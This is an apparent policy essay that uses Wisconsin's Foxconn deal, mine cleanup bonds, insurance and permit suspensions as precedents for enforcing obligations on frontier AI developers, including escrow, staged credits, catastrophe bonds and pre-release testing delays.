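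According to a contract overview from the state's development agency, WEDC (2017), Foxconn had to hire and invest before it received any credits, and an independent accountant had to attest to its figures each year. If it missed a yearly minimum, it got no credits for jobs, and its credits for investment shrank in proportion to the shortfall. In 2018, Foxconn needed 260 full-time workers to earn job credits, but it hired 178 and received none.

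Wisconsin kept its money because it had not yet paid Foxconn. The contract's clawback was much weaker protection. Foxconn would have owed nothing for missing its jobs targets before 2023. By 2029 it could have collected nearly $2.5 billion, but the state could have taken back at most $250 million, about a tenth, for a jobs shortfall that year.

Foxconn's plans shrank, and WEDC told the company that its work so far did not qualify for credits under the 2017 contract, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn Won’t Get State Tax Credits*. WEDC and Foxconn signed a new contract in April 2021. The table draws on the state's documents and on FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*.

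| Term | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
| Jobs for the maximum | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Investment for the maximum | $9 billion | $672 million |
| Credits per promised job | About $219,000 | About $55,000 |
| Length | 15 years | 6 years |
| Clawback | Capped for most breaches after 2022 | All credits, on default |

The governor said the new Foxconn contract saved taxpayers $2.77 billion. That is the difference between the maximum subsidies under the old and new contracts, but Foxconn was never going to earn the old maximum. Michael Farren, a researcher at George Mason University, told WPR that Foxconn would have received nothing under the old contract and that the new one was "throwing good money after bad" (*Foxconn qualifies for second round of state subsidies*). Foxconn collected about $37.4 million under the new contract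 for 2020 and 2021.

Farren is probably right about the old contract, since the state had already refused to pay. The state's better argument is that it was protecting public spending on the site. State Representative Gordon Hintz said the new contract would stay in place only if Foxconn kept its agreement with the local governments. But Foxconn was already bound by that agreement, so Wisconsin was partly paying the company to keep an existing promise.

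The project has since grown again. In 2025 the state offered another $16 million for an expansion, bringing the possible total to $96 million. Schulz reports that Foxconn has more than 1,000 employees in the county, where it makes servers for AI, and expects to add about 700 by mid-2027.

### The houses in Mount Pleasant

The local governments spent money on the project without waiting for Foxconn to meet its commitments. By late July 2019, Mount Pleasant had paid just over $152 million for 132 properties and $7.9 million to relocate people, according to WPR's *Owners Near Foxconn Say They Were Misled. Now Their Homes Are Gone*. The village and county had planned to invest $764 million around the project and later raised that to $911 million. A local watchdog group estimated that by late 2022 they and the state had spent $200 million on land, $185 million on water and sewers, $140 million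 on electricity and $225 million on roads.

The village could not move the sewers to another town, but it had protected itself better than the state's clawback would have. According to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Myth or Fact?*, Foxconn paid $60 million toward land at the start and guaranteed tax revenue as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion, "regardless of what is built." The actual value fell short, so Foxconn made extra payments of $14.3 million for 2023 and $15 million for 2024 (Conquest-Ware, 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*).

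Microsoft then bought much of the land for data centers and finished the first in summer 2026. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive* describes the special tax district as being in a "healthy position" to pay off the cost of preparing the land. The village has every reason to present its own project favorably, but the guarantee has paid out and a second large taxpayer has arrived, so the local money was not simply lost.

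The homeowners can't get their homes back. Michael and Joy Mueller had lived on Braun Road for about 25 years when the village showed them a map with the road widened to four lanes. State emails show that officials had dropped the widening by December 2017. Three months later, the village told the Muellers in an order that it needed their property for the road. They sold for $991,000 plus $233,000 in relocation money, far above the assessed value of $333,500. The village's contractors demolished the house in June 2019. Joy Mueller called the price fair but said she should never have signed. The village's project director replied that the couple had approached the village about selling the whole property.

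No clause in Foxconn's contracts could have restored that house. If the village had bought land in phases, as Foxconn began each part of the factory, most of the neighborhood might still be there. This suggests that a government entering an AI agreement should also delay its own hard-to-reverse steps, such as building power lines for a data center or making an agency dependent on one model, until the developer has met its first conditions.

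### Paying later or in stages

Pay-for-performance can prevent some harm as well as save money, especially with staged release, where each part of a benefit depends on a new check. If a developer had to pass a security inspection to earn each year's tax exemption, the agency might find a weakness before a thief does.

The stages can also be renegotiated, as Wisconsin and Foxconn did once the company had missed enough of them. Both methods mainly protect the government's money, so a developer willing to give up next year's exemption can still release an untested model.

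### Setting money aside

In escrow, a neutral party holds money until someone confirms that the company has kept its promise. The state could put the manufacturer's first $5 million in escrow until the plant opened, but the manufacturer could not then use it to build the plant. Or the company could deposit its own money. American mine operators can similarly leave cash or government securities with the authorities until they have cleaned up their sites. A small company may not be able to spare the money. A frontier developer probably could, but it might accept only a deposit so small that it would barely notice it.

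With a performance bond, the company pays a fee to a third party, called a surety, which promises to pay the government if the company doesn't. The surety can usually demand that money back from the company, so it has a reason to check the company's finances and competence before signing. The government gets paid even if the company is insolvent, provided the surety is not. Foxconn's 2017 contract used a simpler guarantee, under which its parent company would cover 75 percent of any clawback and its chairman, Terry Gou, would personally cover 25 percent.

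### Whether mine cleanup bonds were large enough

Mining is a good precedent because its damage, such as poisoned rivers and unstable slopes, can last long after the company has gone. Before digging, an operator files a cleanup plan and posts a bond, which it gets back after restoring the land. If it abandons the site, the surety can pay out the bond or do the cleanup itself.

In the 1980s, the federal Bureau of Land Management had the power to require bonds for gold, silver and copper mines but rarely did. A 1990 policy generally limited the bonds to $2,000 an acre for mining, whatever the cleanup would cost. *Hardrock Mining* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 48 operations that companies had abandoned without cleaning up. Cleaning up the 43 with cost estimates would cost about $136 million. Bonds and similar guarantees covered $69 million, and government agencies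 and others provided $10.6 million, which left $56.4 million with no source of funding. Some operators had no bond, some bonds were too small, and some guarantors had gone bankrupt.

In 2001, the bureau began requiring full coverage of the estimated cost before work started. It also stopped accepting new corporate guarantees, which depended on the mining company's own finances. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) reports that by October 2017 the bureau held over $3 billion, about $11 million less than it thought it needed. The rule seems to have helped a great deal, though that shortfall is measured against the bureau's own estimates rather than actual cleanup costs.

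Coal is a better test because more than 450 coal bonds were forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO found, according to Courthouse News, that the money was enough in about 52 percent of cases and too little in 22 percent. States did not yet know the result in the other 26 percent. The bond was therefore large enough in about 70 percent of the cases with a known result.

Long-term treatment of polluted water was the hardest cost to predict. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that regulators struggled to get more money from operators when such costs turned up later. It also asked Congress to stop letting coal companies guarantee cleanups with only their own finances, which Congress had not done by February 2026. A wealthy AI developer would probably ask to do the same, but its guarantee would be worth least after a disaster.

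West Virginia let coal companies post smaller bonds if they paid a tax on coal production into a shared cleanup fund. In 2021, state auditors reported that the bonds would cover less than 10 percent of cleanup costs, according to ProPublica's *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up Coal Industry Messes*. The fund was supposed to cover the rest, but the tax raises less money when coal production declines, which is also when companies go bankrupt. A later draft study projected that the fund would stay solvent through 2043. A mining engineer who had long served on the fund's advisory council called such estimates unrealistic.

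A bond that is too small also weakens enforcement. If a cleanup costs $100 million and the bond covers $10 million, officials who push the company into bankruptcy may leave the state with a $90 million bill, so they have good reason to keep granting extensions. A bill that Representative Chris Deluzio introduced in January 2026 would raise the minimum coal bond and require a new calculation whenever a mine changes hands, according to congress.wiki's *Bond Improvement and Reclamation Assurance Act of 2026* (2026).

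An AI catastrophe resembles the polluted water more than the damaged land. Nobody can estimate the damage from a stolen model in advance the way an engineer can measure a pit and price the soil needed to fill it. A bond could more sensibly cover limited jobs with known costs, such as investigating a break-in or hiring an outside tester when the developer fails to. The agreement would have to give that tester access to the model, because a surety can send its own bulldozers to an abandoned mine but can't test a model that the developer won't share.

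### Insurance for frontier developers

Compulsory insurance could compensate outsiders, who receive nothing from a clawback. A developer would need a policy before releasing a model, and an insurer that expected to pay for accidents could charge developers with weak security more or refuse to cover them. Similarly, operators of American nuclear plants must already carry liability insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its policy covers.

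*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurance could regulate frontier developers. It reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. That expectation is useful for ordinary accidents but is weak evidence about an AI catastrophe, which insurers have never had to pay for.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes several proposals for losses on that scale. In one, frontier developers would jointly own a nonprofit insurer and effectively cover each other. This would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, and the insurer could employ people who understand the technology. But it could run into the same trouble as West Virginia's cleanup fund, because it would have only a handful of members and a disaster could cut the whole industry's revenue just as they had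 to pay.

Another proposal is a catastrophe bond. Unlike with a performance bond, investors supply the money in advance. They earn interest while nothing goes wrong and lose their investment if a defined disaster happens. If a developer sold $1 billion of these bonds to investors who saw a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the investors would want at least $10 million a year for the risk, and probably much more. A sudden rise in the return they demanded would suggest that they had become more worried. But investors know less about a model than its developer does, and they have no reason to charge for disasters so bad that money would no longer matter.

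The same work suggests strict liability for some catastrophic harms, so that a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Insurers would then focus on the technology's risks rather than legal arguments about fault. If paying for the damage would bankrupt the developer, the rest of the industry would cover what the developer could not. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could similarly give insurers a liability to insure, depending on how Congress wrote it.

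These measures pay for harm after it happens. Insurance prevents harm only if premiums change what developers do, but insurers with no past catastrophes to study may charge careful and careless developers much the same.

### Suspending a permit or access

Suspension can stop a dangerous activity. The Bureau of Land Management can suspend a mine that breaks the rules on bonds and later revoke its approval. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models offline within a few hours.

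Officials often wait much longer. In 2021, a West Virginia inspector told Lexington Coal Company to deal with a dangerous cliff at its Twilight mine by the next day. Over the next two years, the state extended the deadline 25 times, accepting the company's explanation that bad weather had delayed the work. In 2022, parts of a hillside at the mine collapsed into a stream. After six months with no cleanup, the state suspended the mine's permit. The two sides quickly settled and the stream was clean again, though other violations continued.

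The suspension worked, but only after the hillside had fallen. It also put limited pressure on Lexington, which was producing little coal at Twilight and had less to lose from a halt than a busy mine would.

A frontier developer earning millions of dollars a day from a model has far more to lose. An agency could suspend customers' access to a model on the developer's own servers and restore it once the developer had fixed the problem. It could not block the use of copies that people had stolen or downloaded, and a suspension that cuts off hospitals or the military could itself cause harm.

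### Acting before anyone knows the risk

A government that acts before harm appears may be trying to prevent harm that would never have happened. Mining regulators misjudged water pollution even after decades of experience, and AI regulators have much less experience to draw on. Because current safety tests are limited, regulators could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. In the earlier example, each mistaken 30-day delay would cost the developer $277 million.

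One reply is that an agency can enforce procedures without predicting a disaster, by checking that the developer has completed the required tests, handed over the full results and waited 30 days. The mining bureau similarly requires a cleanup plan, a cost estimate and a bond before anyone digs, without having to prove that the mine will poison a river. But even simple checks need staff. In 2004, GAO found mines operating without the required bonds or with outdated plans.

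Each check has to be timed to the danger it addresses. Thieves can steal weights before a developer releases a model, so a security inspection should come before a large training run begins. Tests for dangerous abilities can't start until there is a model to test, and they should continue during training if the developer plans to use the model internally.

The reply is persuasive, but legislators still have to judge risk when they decide which models to cover, what to test for and how long developers should wait. They can at least make those decisions in public and apply them to every developer, before any company has a finished model worth billions of dollars. That should be easier than persuading an official to stop a particular release just before it is due.

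Deciding what to do after a bad test is harder, because a developer that had followed every procedure could still release the model once the 30 days were up. The rule could add another 30 days if the outside tester found a listed ability, but someone would eventually have to decide whether the new safeguards were good enough. Warner's Secure AI Act would leave that decision to the developer.
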